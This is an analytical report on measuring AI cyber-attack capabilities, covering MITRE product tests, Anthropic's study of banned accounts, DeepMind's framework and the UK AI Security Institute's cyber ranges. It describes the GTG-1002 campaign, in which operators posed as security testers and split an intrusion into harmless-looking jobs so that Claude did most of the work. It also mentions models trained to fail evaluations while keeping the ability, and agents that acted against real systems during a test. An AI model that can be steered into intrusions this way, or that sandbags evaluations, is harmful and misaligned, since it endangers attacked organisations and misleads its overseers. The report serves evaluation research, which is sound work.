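An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose an attack has five stages, and any one method has a 50% chance of working at each stage. A script with a single method per stage succeeds only if all five work:

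0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03, or about 3%.

If the attacker instead has three methods at every stage, it fails a stage only when all three fail, which happens 12.5% of the time (0.5³). It therefore gets through each stage 87.5% of the time and completes all five about 51% of the time (0.875⁵). The security product is equally good in both cases, but it stops 97% of the scripted attacks and 49% of the adaptive ones.

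This assumes that the methods are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another works. It also assumes that the stages are independent and that the attacker can try all three methods without being noticed. Real networks break each of these assumptions. Three ways of stealing a password might all fail against the same physical security key. A failed attempt may alert someone who then removes the intruder. A company that is careless about defending one stage is often careless about the next.

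| Assumption | One method per stage | Three methods per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 3% | 51% |
| At each stage, a 50% chance that one defence decides the fate of all three methods | 3% | 15% |
| One defence always decides the fate of all three methods | 3% | 3% |
| Each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the attacker thrown out | 3% | 29% |
| Half of companies are weak (each method works 90% of the time) and half are strong (10%) | 30% | 50% |

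The advantage of adapting ranges from none to a factor of 16. It disappears when a single strong defence covers every option, which is a good reason to use one. Where the advantage is large, a scripted test overstates how well the defences work. The script's result is 3% in four of the five rows, so a tester with only that number couldn't tell which of those rows described the real network.

### Letting software choose the next step

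MITRE already has software that could do some of the adapting. Infosecurity Magazine reports that MITRE runs the Evaluations on Caldera, its own platform for automated adversary emulation, and the public ATT&CK Evaluations library has past plans in a format Caldera can read. Caldera can follow such a plan from start to finish or select actions as it goes. Its operator gives it a set of small actions and the facts each one requires, such as the name of another computer. Caldera stores the facts it finds during the attack, and a component called a planner picks the next action. For instance, if one action finds a password, the planner can try that password on other machines.

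This solves part of the problem of blocked routes. If the operator has supplied three methods for a stage, Caldera can try another when the first fails. But someone has to write all the methods and keep them up to date as attackers change. In the five-stage example, that means 15 methods instead of five. Caldera also can't use a fact it was never set up to recognise. In the Scattered Spider script, the intruder opens a diagram of the company's network, from which a person could learn a good deal about where to go next. A conventional planner can't use the diagram unless someone has written code to interpret it.

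An AI agent could read the diagram and might think of a method that isn't in the library. Putting an agent in charge of the attack would make the emulation far more adaptive but also less predictable. That unpredictability is a serious drawback, given AISI's experience with agents that acted against real people and systems during a cyber evaluation.

### Why testers still use scripts

Scripted attacks are useful largely because they are predictable. MITRE can run the same steps against 11 products, and if a product misses step 7, the vendor can fix the problem and repeat that step. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* adds that a planned sequence can perform the same technique in several ways, to check that a product detects the behaviour in general and not just one example of it. Scripts are also safer, because the testers know beforehand which machines each action will affect.

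Comparing products takes many runs when the attacker adapts. Suppose an adaptive attacker beats one product 50% of the time and another 40% of the time. A tester would need nearly 400 runs against each product to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that the difference was not luck. MITRE spends several days on each vendor, which is long enough to answer a narrower question with a scripted attack.

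Although vendors faced the same script in 2025, their results were not fully comparable. Forrester notes that vendors used to enter mainly their EDR tools, but in 2025 they brought different combinations of products. Trend Micro, for example, added network and cloud security software, and Cyberani used a managed service. A buyer who wanted only the EDR tool could not tell from the published result how well that tool performed.

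A sensible compromise would be to use scripted attacks to find out which steps a product misses, and a smaller number of adaptive attacks to find out whether those misses matter. Any claim that a product will stop a determined group should rest mostly on the adaptive attacks.

### The same problem in AI benchmarks

A fixed AI benchmark, which gives every model the same tasks, has much the same strengths and weaknesses as MITRE's tests. Testers can easily repeat it and compare models directly, but developers or their models can learn its contents, and scores then rise faster than ability. This may happen by accident, through the kind of contamination that OpenAI suspected in ExploitBench. A developer may also do it deliberately by training a model on thousands of exercises that closely resemble the benchmark, just as vendors chose settings to suit MITRE's criteria in 2024.

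A security vendor always wants a high score on MITRE's tests, whereas an AI developer may want a high score on a cyber benchmark that it uses for advertising and a low one on a test that could delay a release. Training to the second kind of test would mean teaching the model to refuse or fail the particular tasks that evaluators use, while leaving the underlying ability in place. A developer could get a similar result without any deception by putting little effort into elicitation.

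MITRE's harmless-activity test also has an AI counterpart, a benchmark from Amazon's cloud division that mixes real software flaws with safe code that looks risky. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports many false positives. Both tests need harmless cases because a model can find every flaw by flagging everything, just as a security product can catch every intruder by alerting on everything.

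In the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities, however, the model being tested is the attacker, so it can adapt if the testers let it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI let models do this in its Zero Energy network, which had no planted attack path. The models had to find their own way in, so they could not score highly by following an intended route.

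Evaluators can keep some tasks private to check whether developers have trained a model for the test. In its managed-service rounds, MITRE similarly tells vendors only the category of threat. If a model does much better on published tasks than on private ones of the same kind and difficulty, its developer has probably prepared it for the benchmark, and the private score is the better guide to what an attacker could do with it.

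## What 832 banned accounts showed about how attackers use AI

A private test task is a poor guide if it looks nothing like what attackers do. AI companies have unusually good evidence on this, because many attackers use models the companies host, and every request passes through the companies' systems. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account did with Anthropic's model, Claude, to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The most dangerous attacker they found had a fairly ordinary list of techniques, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a test from such lists.

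### From account records to a risk score

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. For each account, it wrote a summary of the activity, identified the methods in the summary and matched them to v18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. This produced 13,873 observed actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

That is about 17 actions per account, and the median account used 16 techniques, so an "action" seems to mean one account using one technique, no matter how many times. If so, a spy group that sent thousands of requests may add little more to the totals than a lone criminal who spent a few evenings working on a password stealer.

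Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, intelligence about the attacker, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | Claude's ability to help with the requested harm, and access through tools that allow automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm from the AI's part in the operation |

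Claude grades technical skill from the user's prompts and tool use. Anthropic's safety classifiers, automated systems that detect harmful use, supply part of the impact score, and human investigators supply the rest.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add them. Suppose somebody has written working malware and gets full marks for threat and vulnerability, but has no known victim. Multiplying gives a score of 0, while adding gives 70. Adding makes sense for a company that wants to stop this person before there is a victim, but it also means the score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack would succeed.

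### What the attackers wanted help with

Most of the banned accounts sought help preparing attacks. Guru and colleagues found that 574 accounts (69%) used Claude to develop attack tools, nearly always malware. About 65% used it to disguise code or files so that security software would not recognise them, and 55% to disable or get around security tools. In all, 84% used at least one technique for evading defences.

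Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one computer in a victim's network to others. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high score among all the techniques. Stealing stored passwords and planting web shells were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts. Phishing was about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

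This result partly follows from how the score works. An attacker moving through a network already has a victim, and so gets impact points that a malware writer with no known target may not. The result still helps test writers because it shows how much the most common uses of AI differ from the most worrying ones. Lateral movement made up 0.7% of all observed actions, so a tester who drew 50 tasks in proportion to those actions would probably include none on lateral movement.

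The number of techniques an attacker uses and the attacker's technical skill are traditional signs of danger, but both were only weakly related to an account's risk score. The correlation was 0.27 for number of techniques and 0.28 for skill, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers removed skill from the risk score before calculating the second figure, to avoid comparing skill with itself. Squaring the correlations shows that each factor could account for only 7% or 8% of the variation in risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, which is what one would expect if Claude supplied techniques that the users had never learned.

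### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The techniques changed much less. Searching a victim's network for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI further into their attacks, although they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

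The researchers probably give too little weight to better detection. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after it discovered an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, close to the boundary between the two halves. A better classifier finds more of the serious cases. It can also find more evidence about each one, which may raise an attacker's score even if their behaviour has not changed. If Anthropic aimed the new classifiers at activity inside networks, that would also produce the kind of shift in techniques that the researchers saw.

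Counting accounts above a threshold can also exaggerate a small change. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an increase of about 6 points in the average would move the share from 33% to 56%. Anthropic could test the rival explanation by running its later detectors over stored records from the first half and scoring every account with the same version of the graders. I think the published figures show a real increase, but its size is uncertain.

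### The GTG-1002 campaign

MITRE added the espionage campaign to ATT&CK in v19. Anthropic calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the roughly 30 targets. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

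The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The framework tracked progress, passed results from one stage to the next and changed later requests based on what Claude had found.

People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to begin breaking in, whether to use stolen logins and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. Claude also slowed the group down by reporting logins that did not work and presenting public information as important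 discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics in the GTG-1002 campaign. MITRE's own entry for the campaign has 26 rows, so the count depends partly on the analyst. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar range of techniques, and several low-risk ones had more than 30, yet GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. The researchers attribute the score to an AI agent chaining the stages together and making decisions along the way.

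The score alone can't establish this, because no part of it measures chaining directly. A state-backed group that broke into government agencies would get many of the same points even if people had typed every command. The record of the operation is better evidence, because it shows that at its peak the framework made several requests per second, which no human operator could do by hand, and Claude worked on several targets at once.

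### What a count of techniques misses

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published five months before the study, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommended mapping AI evaluations to frameworks such as ATT&CK. They argued that this would make it easier to judge whether a model works at current attackers' level of skill and complexity, and would stop testers from concentrating on one class of threat.

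The 832 accounts support the argument about coverage. A tester who maps a set of tasks to ATT&CK can see, for example, that the set has 20 tasks on software flaws and none on evasion. But the mapping looks like a weak way to compare a model with real attackers, since GTG-1002 was a medium-risk attacker by number of techniques.

Testing techniques separately can hide a large difference between agents. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and one agent completes each step 95% of the time and another 99%. They score almost the same on separate exercises, but if every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the first agent completes the whole attack about 21% of the time and the second about 74%.

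| Agent | Success on a single step | Success on all 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Less reliable | 95% | 21% |
| More reliable | 99% | 74% |
| Less reliable, but notices each failure and tries once more | 95% at each try | 93% |

Being able to notice a failure and try again helps more here than the extra reliability. Like the earlier five-stage example, the calculation assumes that steps are independent and that failures raise no alarm, so the real advantage would usually be smaller.

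In addition to mapping, Jackson and colleagues recommend open-ended tasks in which a model has to chain actions and decide with partial information. It is reasonable to use ATT&CK to check what a set of tests covers, and whole attacks to judge how capable the model is. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for autonomous decisions that cut across techniques. The AI entries in v20 did not fill this gap.

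Testing only what a model can do alone would be an overcorrection, because it would miss the harm that a competent person can do with the model's help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. The investigators concluded that autonomy increases the speed and scale of an attack, but that severity depends on many other things.

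The same investigators found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker they looked at, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available frameworks now provide much of the scaffold. One hacktivist, working alone, got into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. A Russian espionage group had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until those products no longer detected it. The scripted attackers in MITRE's product tests cannot adapt in this way. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, so a list of techniques would have shown little change. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

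### Who is missing from the data

All 832 accounts belonged to users of one company's models. A criminal may ask Claude for malware and then do the rest by hand or with another company's model. The hacktivist's agents, for example, compared findings from several AI models. If attackers use other companies' models for lateral movement, the 6.5% figure is too low to reflect how often they use AI for it.

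The data also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. Some attackers use stolen access keys, so their activity looks like the legitimate owners' activity. The study also treats each account as one actor, but an attacker can open several accounts, as GTG-1002 did.

Anthropic then kept only accounts with enough detail to map. This probably favours heavy users of Claude, and 80% of those in the study used Claude Code, which can leave a long record of commands. So the typical banned user may well have tried fewer than 16 techniques.

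Another problem is that Claude graded users' skill, and errors in its grades would weaken the measured link between skill and risk. If only half of the variation in the grades reflected real differences in skill, a measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about 0.40, and skill would still explain only 16% of the variation in risk. Removing the skill grades also left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so errors in them cannot have had much effect on which accounts ranked highest. That check does not cover the classifiers' contribution to the impact score.

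CGTN (2026) reported in May that Verizon's annual study of data breaches had found AI's main impact to be "currently operational", meaning that attackers were automating methods defenders already knew how to detect. Verizon's analysis used 11 months of the same Anthropic data, so it provides weaker confirmation than a study of separate data would. Verizon said its assessment might already be obsolete, and National Law Review called the data dated because it did not cover Mythos, a far more capable model that Anthropic had announced in April.

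These gaps affect the percentages much more than the individual cases. The 6.5% figure can't be taken as the share of all attackers who use AI for lateral movement. But a single well-documented campaign is enough to prove that attackers can use an AI agent to chain together the steps of an attack, and a test writer can start from that.

### How Google DeepMind turned 12,000 cases into 50 tasks

Google DeepMind had already built a test from records of misuse. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They combined these with records of other attacks and chose seven types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

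- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- interception of communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- attacks on previously unknown software flaws
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

The researchers compare this selection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They wanted to track how the cost of typical attacks changed as AI improved.

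The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many working days it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, assuming an expert of median skill at Google who had no AI tools. The researchers converted those days into dollars. Weaponisation, which includes preparing malware and other attack tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19% on average.

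How much a model lowers the cost of an attack depends on which stage it helps with. If AI halved the cost of weaponisation, the average attack would become 18% cheaper. Halving the cost of installation, which accounts for 3% of the total, would save less than 2%. An agent that halved the cost of every stage would save 50%, more than a model could save by eliminating weaponisation altogether, so there is good reason to look beyond single bottlenecks once attackers have agents like GTG-1002's.

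To test the bottleneck skills, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from the library of Pattern Labs, a testing company. Because the library was private, the model was less likely to have seen the challenges in training. In each, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness, avoiding detection or working through a simulated network. It had 30 turns, with one command per turn.

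Finally, the researchers ran the challenges on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 11 of the 50, including only one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of tasks in operational security, which covers avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity, and on about 6% of tasks in exploiting software flaws. It often mistyped commands or repeated small variations of a failed approach. The researchers concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and did not yet give them breakthrough abilities.

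Converting test scores to costs is the least certain part of the method. A model that solves 40% of a set of puzzles does not necessarily make the corresponding stage of an attack 40% cheaper, especially if a person has to check every answer. The cost estimates are also sensitive to outliers. The average cost of attackers' final actions on a target was $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign included, and $16,500 without it.

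### How the 2025 data has aged

Rodriguez and colleagues published their framework in March 2025, and Anthropic detected GTG-1002 six months later. By then, the limit of 30 commands was far below what a real attacker would allow, since GTG-1002's framework made thousands of requests at its peak. A low score under that limit is weak evidence of how an agent would perform if it could work for hours.

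The misuse in Google's records was also of an earlier kind. The published examples include researching known software flaws, adding encryption to malware and making fraudulent emails more persuasive. In most of the examples, a person asked for help and then carried out the attack. None of the seven attack types covers an agent running several stages by itself or the theft of access to AI systems. Anthropic's investigators found that such theft had become a criminal trade by 2026.

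Bottlenecks also move. The experts' estimates are still a useful baseline for people working without AI, but 69% of Anthropic's banned accounts were using Claude to develop tools, which is part of weaponisation, the most expensive stage. If AI cut the cost of weaponisation by 90% and changed nothing else, reconnaissance would become the largest stage, at about 28% of the remaining cost. Tests of weaponisation would then be measuring a stage that no longer held attackers back.

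One of Rodriguez and colleagues' conclusions has held up well. They argued that testers paid too much attention to exploiting software flaws and too little to evasion, and 84% of the accounts in Anthropic's later study had used Claude for evasion. Their general method also still works, because Google DeepMind can repeat each step with newer cases. They promised to keep updating the attack types, bottlenecks and tests as real misuse changed.

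### Writing a task from a recorded attack

A team that did this today could start with GTG-1002. It would build a practice network and give the agent the attackers' goal, such as finding a company's confidential designs, without telling it how to get there. The agent would have ordinary security tools and a scaffold that kept notes between sessions, as the attackers' framework did.

The team should run the task both with the agent alone and with the agent assisted by a person who makes the decisions that GTG-1002's operators kept for themselves. Comparing the results would show how much the model gains from a few minutes of human attention. The score should record how many stages the agent linked without help, which failures it noticed and how much of the person's time it needed, because a simple pass or fail would leave out these details.

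The public account leaves out many details, including the exact layout of the victims' networks. The team would have to invent these details and say so, as MITRE did in its plan for APT3.

The team could also use the campaign's failures, for example by leaving expired passwords on the practice network to see whether the agent reports them as a success. An agent that tries a password, finds it no longer works and looks for another way in has overcome a weakness that made extra work for GTG-1002's operators.

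## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and how quickly models solved them

AISI has built practice networks, which it calls cyber ranges. An AI agent starts with a computer connected to a simulated company's network and tries to reach a goal deep inside it. In April and May 2026, models solved both of the ranges AISI was then using. AISI then introduced a much harder range, Zero Energy, which had taken five months to build. Two models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it.

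### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on an office network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network as about 20 computers in four sub-networks, with planted weaknesses that form a 32-step chain. The agent starts with access to the network, so the simulation doesn't test phishing or any other way of getting in. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

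AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gave 14 hours. In that paper, the best attempt by any model completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours. The last ten steps therefore account for more than half of the expert's time, at about 48 minutes each compared with 16 minutes for the earlier ones.

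Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models had trouble getting through the ordinary office network in front of the industrial equipment.

The paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed an average of 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps. Models seemed years away from solving either network. A straight line through the two averages for The Last Ones would have reached step 32 in early 2030.

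### April and May 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. That average matched the best attempt by any model in the earlier paper. Some of the improvement came from a budget of 100 million tokens, ten times the budget used for the straight line to 2030, but Opus 4.6 averaged only 16 steps with the same 100 million.

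OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range. According to gentic.news, AISI first reported that it did so in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's next results, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the figure at 3 of 10, and the post doesn't explain the change. Those results came out on 13 May, going by the date in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

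The same post reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so changing GPT-5.5's count from 2 to 3 makes little difference. Even Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck, because two sets of ten attempts by equally capable models would differ by that much about a third of the time. The first completion of a range is more informative, because one success proves that a model can do the whole attack, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

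By July, results on The Last Ones hardly distinguished the best models from one another. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation in AISI's tests. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the most capable models, and said it would build defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to the technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a route through an enterprise network when the designers had not planted one.

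The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Zorz describes it as having three separately administered Windows networks, for corporate work, management and research. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, runs endpoint protection, and gives its most privileged administrators a dedicated workstation. The model starts on an attacker's computer with a connection to the company but no login. Its goal is to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave the model no other guidance.

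*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results that AISI published on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. Its twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

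| Range | What it simulates | Planted route? | First known solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended office network, 32 steps | Yes | April 2026 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | Yes | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened research company | No | By mid-November 2026 | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 |

The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges. MITRE's scripted attackers can't do this, and models have less need to do it in a range with a planted route.

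Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, which The Last Ones could barely have done, since Sol nearly completed it. But Sol never solved Zero Energy and Astra solved it every time, though OpenAI released the two models about two months apart. A model halfway between them might have solved the range half the time, which would have given AISI some warning. Zero Energy also had no planted route, so until a model solved it, repeated failures could have meant either that the models were too weak or that the network had no way in.

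Models that solve the same range can still differ in how long they take and how much they cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A pass rate would show no difference between the two models, but the lower cost would matter to an attacker with many targets.

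### How Zero Energy differs from a real company

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, as is usual in capability tests. The other caveats concern the simulated network.

The most awkward problem is a mistake in the router's configuration. It let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into one of the company's outward-facing computers, as AISI had intended. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. The mistake did not make the rest of the attack easy, though. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed every time.

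Zero Energy also had no security team or AI system to investigate alerts or shut the intruder out, only endpoint protection that ran automatically. Fifteen hours of experiments on a company's internal services would give a watchful team many chances to notice the intruder. Many companies are less watchful. Mandiant found that intruders in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. In April, AISI had planned ranges with endpoint protection, active monitoring and real-time incident response, and Zero Energy fulfils only part of that plan.

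Some of the protections were also weaker than a careful company's. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it did not work well on virtual machines running inside others. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. But the network was small and tidy, with no real users, forgotten old systems or cloud accounts. Attackers often get in through these, so their absence may have made Zero Energy harder to attack in some respects than an ordinary company.

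This may explain an apparent conflict with Irregular, which found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, though AISI had left some protections off. "Hardened" covers a wide range of networks, so a claim that a model can or can't break into one should come with a list of the defences that were running.

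AISI nonetheless regards its result as a lower limit on what the models can do, according to 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved it. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the newest models could well compromise some British companies, given the standard of security the NCSC usually sees. The NCSC also advised organisations to redo any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, so those assessments had gone out of date as well as AISI's tests.

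### Measuring progress in hours of expert work

There are too few ranges to show a steady trend, so AISI uses a larger set of short, self-contained tasks to measure how fast models are improving. Each task requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

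AISI uses a model's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, which AISI sets at 80%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would complete 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits a curve through the horizons of the best models at each date to find how long the horizon takes to double.

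In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model moved that only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend.

The research non-profit METR measures horizons on software tasks, which need related but broader skills. In May, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). METR's main figures use a 50% success rate, so its horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's, although the doubling times are close.

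By May, AISI's tasks were too easy to give precise horizons for the newest models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time and failed the sixth only because of AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that low limit so it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

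### How long a test should last

The doubling time gives a simple way to predict when a test will saturate. Suppose the best model's horizon today is H hours and doubles every D months. After t months the horizon will be:

H × 2^(t/D)

The test runs out when the horizon reaches L, the length of its longest task. Setting the expression equal to L and solving for t gives the test's expected life:

life = D × log₂(L/H)

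The logarithm is the number of times today's models' horizon must double to match the hardest task. A one-hour horizon reaches eight hours after three doublings and 12 hours after about 3.6, so the expected life is 29 months with AISI's older doubling time, 17 with its newer one and 13 with METR's.

If models keep improving while testers spend five months building a test, as AISI did with Zero Energy, the test will be useful for five months less.

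| Doubling time | Expected life | Life left after five months of building | Expected life after a sudden eightfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 29 months | 24 months | 5 months |
| 4.7 months | 17 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 3.6 months | 13 months | 8 months | 2 months |

Making the tasks longer does little to extend a test's useful life. Doubling the longest task from 12 hours to 24 adds one doubling time, which is less than four months at METR's rate. To last three years at that rate, a test would need room for ten doublings, which means a task that takes an expert 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. Very few experts would have the time to check how long such a task takes.

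For the same reason, errors in the estimated length of a task don't matter much. AISI's two figures for The Last Ones, 14 and 20 hours, differ by half a doubling, which is about two months of the test's useful life at the faster doubling rates. Errors in the doubling time matter more. In November 2025, a tester with a 12-hour test and models with a one-hour horizon would have expected the test to last until April 2028. Three months later, AISI's new estimate would have made that date a year earlier.

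The formula also overestimates how long a test stays useful. If a test has only a few long tasks, it becomes unreliable before the horizon reaches the length of the longest one, because a couple of lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. If the results are reliable only until the horizon reaches half that length, testers lose one more doubling time. The formula doesn't properly apply to ranges either, because AISI does not use them to estimate horizons.

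### Jumps between models

Horizons increase in jumps when new models are released, rather than along a smooth curve. A model with eight times the horizon of the one before would use up three of the 3.6 doublings on the day it came out. The last column of the table shows how long a test would remain useful after such a jump. This is five months or less at every doubling time, so a test that takes five months to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

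Models solved AISI's own tasks sooner than the formula would have predicted. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon, about 5.5 doublings short of the 12-hour task. At 4.7 months per doubling, reaching 12 hours should have taken 26 months. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time for cyber work, but even if the best one had twice its horizon, it should have taken 21 months. Mythos Preview was solving all the longest tasks about seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release.

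Capabilities can jump without a new product. The newer checkpoint that solved Cooling Tower had the same name as the model that failed it in April. Testers who retest only when a developer announces a new model could miss such a change.

In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The Zero Energy results suggest a faster trend, because models went from never solving a hardened network to always solving it a few months later. AISI describes the results as evidence of a rapid advance since April, and 陈 reports that AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026.

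A test's expected life works better as an upper limit than as a schedule. Instead of waiting for a date, testers could start building a replacement when the best model reaches a fixed fraction of the longest task. If doublings take 3.6 months and a new test takes five months to build, starting at half the longest task, with one doubling left, is too late. Starting at a quarter leaves two doublings, or 7.2 months, which is enough time for ordinary progress but not for an eightfold jump. Testers can protect against such a jump only by having a harder test ready in advance.

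AISI now seems to use ranges at several levels of difficulty. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) mentions three new ranges with stronger security measures than the old ones, as well as a hardest range that neither model completed. Having several levels makes it more likely that the tests can still measure models after a large jump in capability.

### What a replacement costs

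The median run on Zero Energy cost at most a few hundred dollars, while building the range took AISI five months and required help from a security company and another government agency. Testers can save some of that work by modifying a range they already have. For example, AISI could repair Zero Energy's router, turn on the missing protections and add defenders without designing a new simulated company. In May, AISI said it planned to improve existing ranges as well as build new ones.

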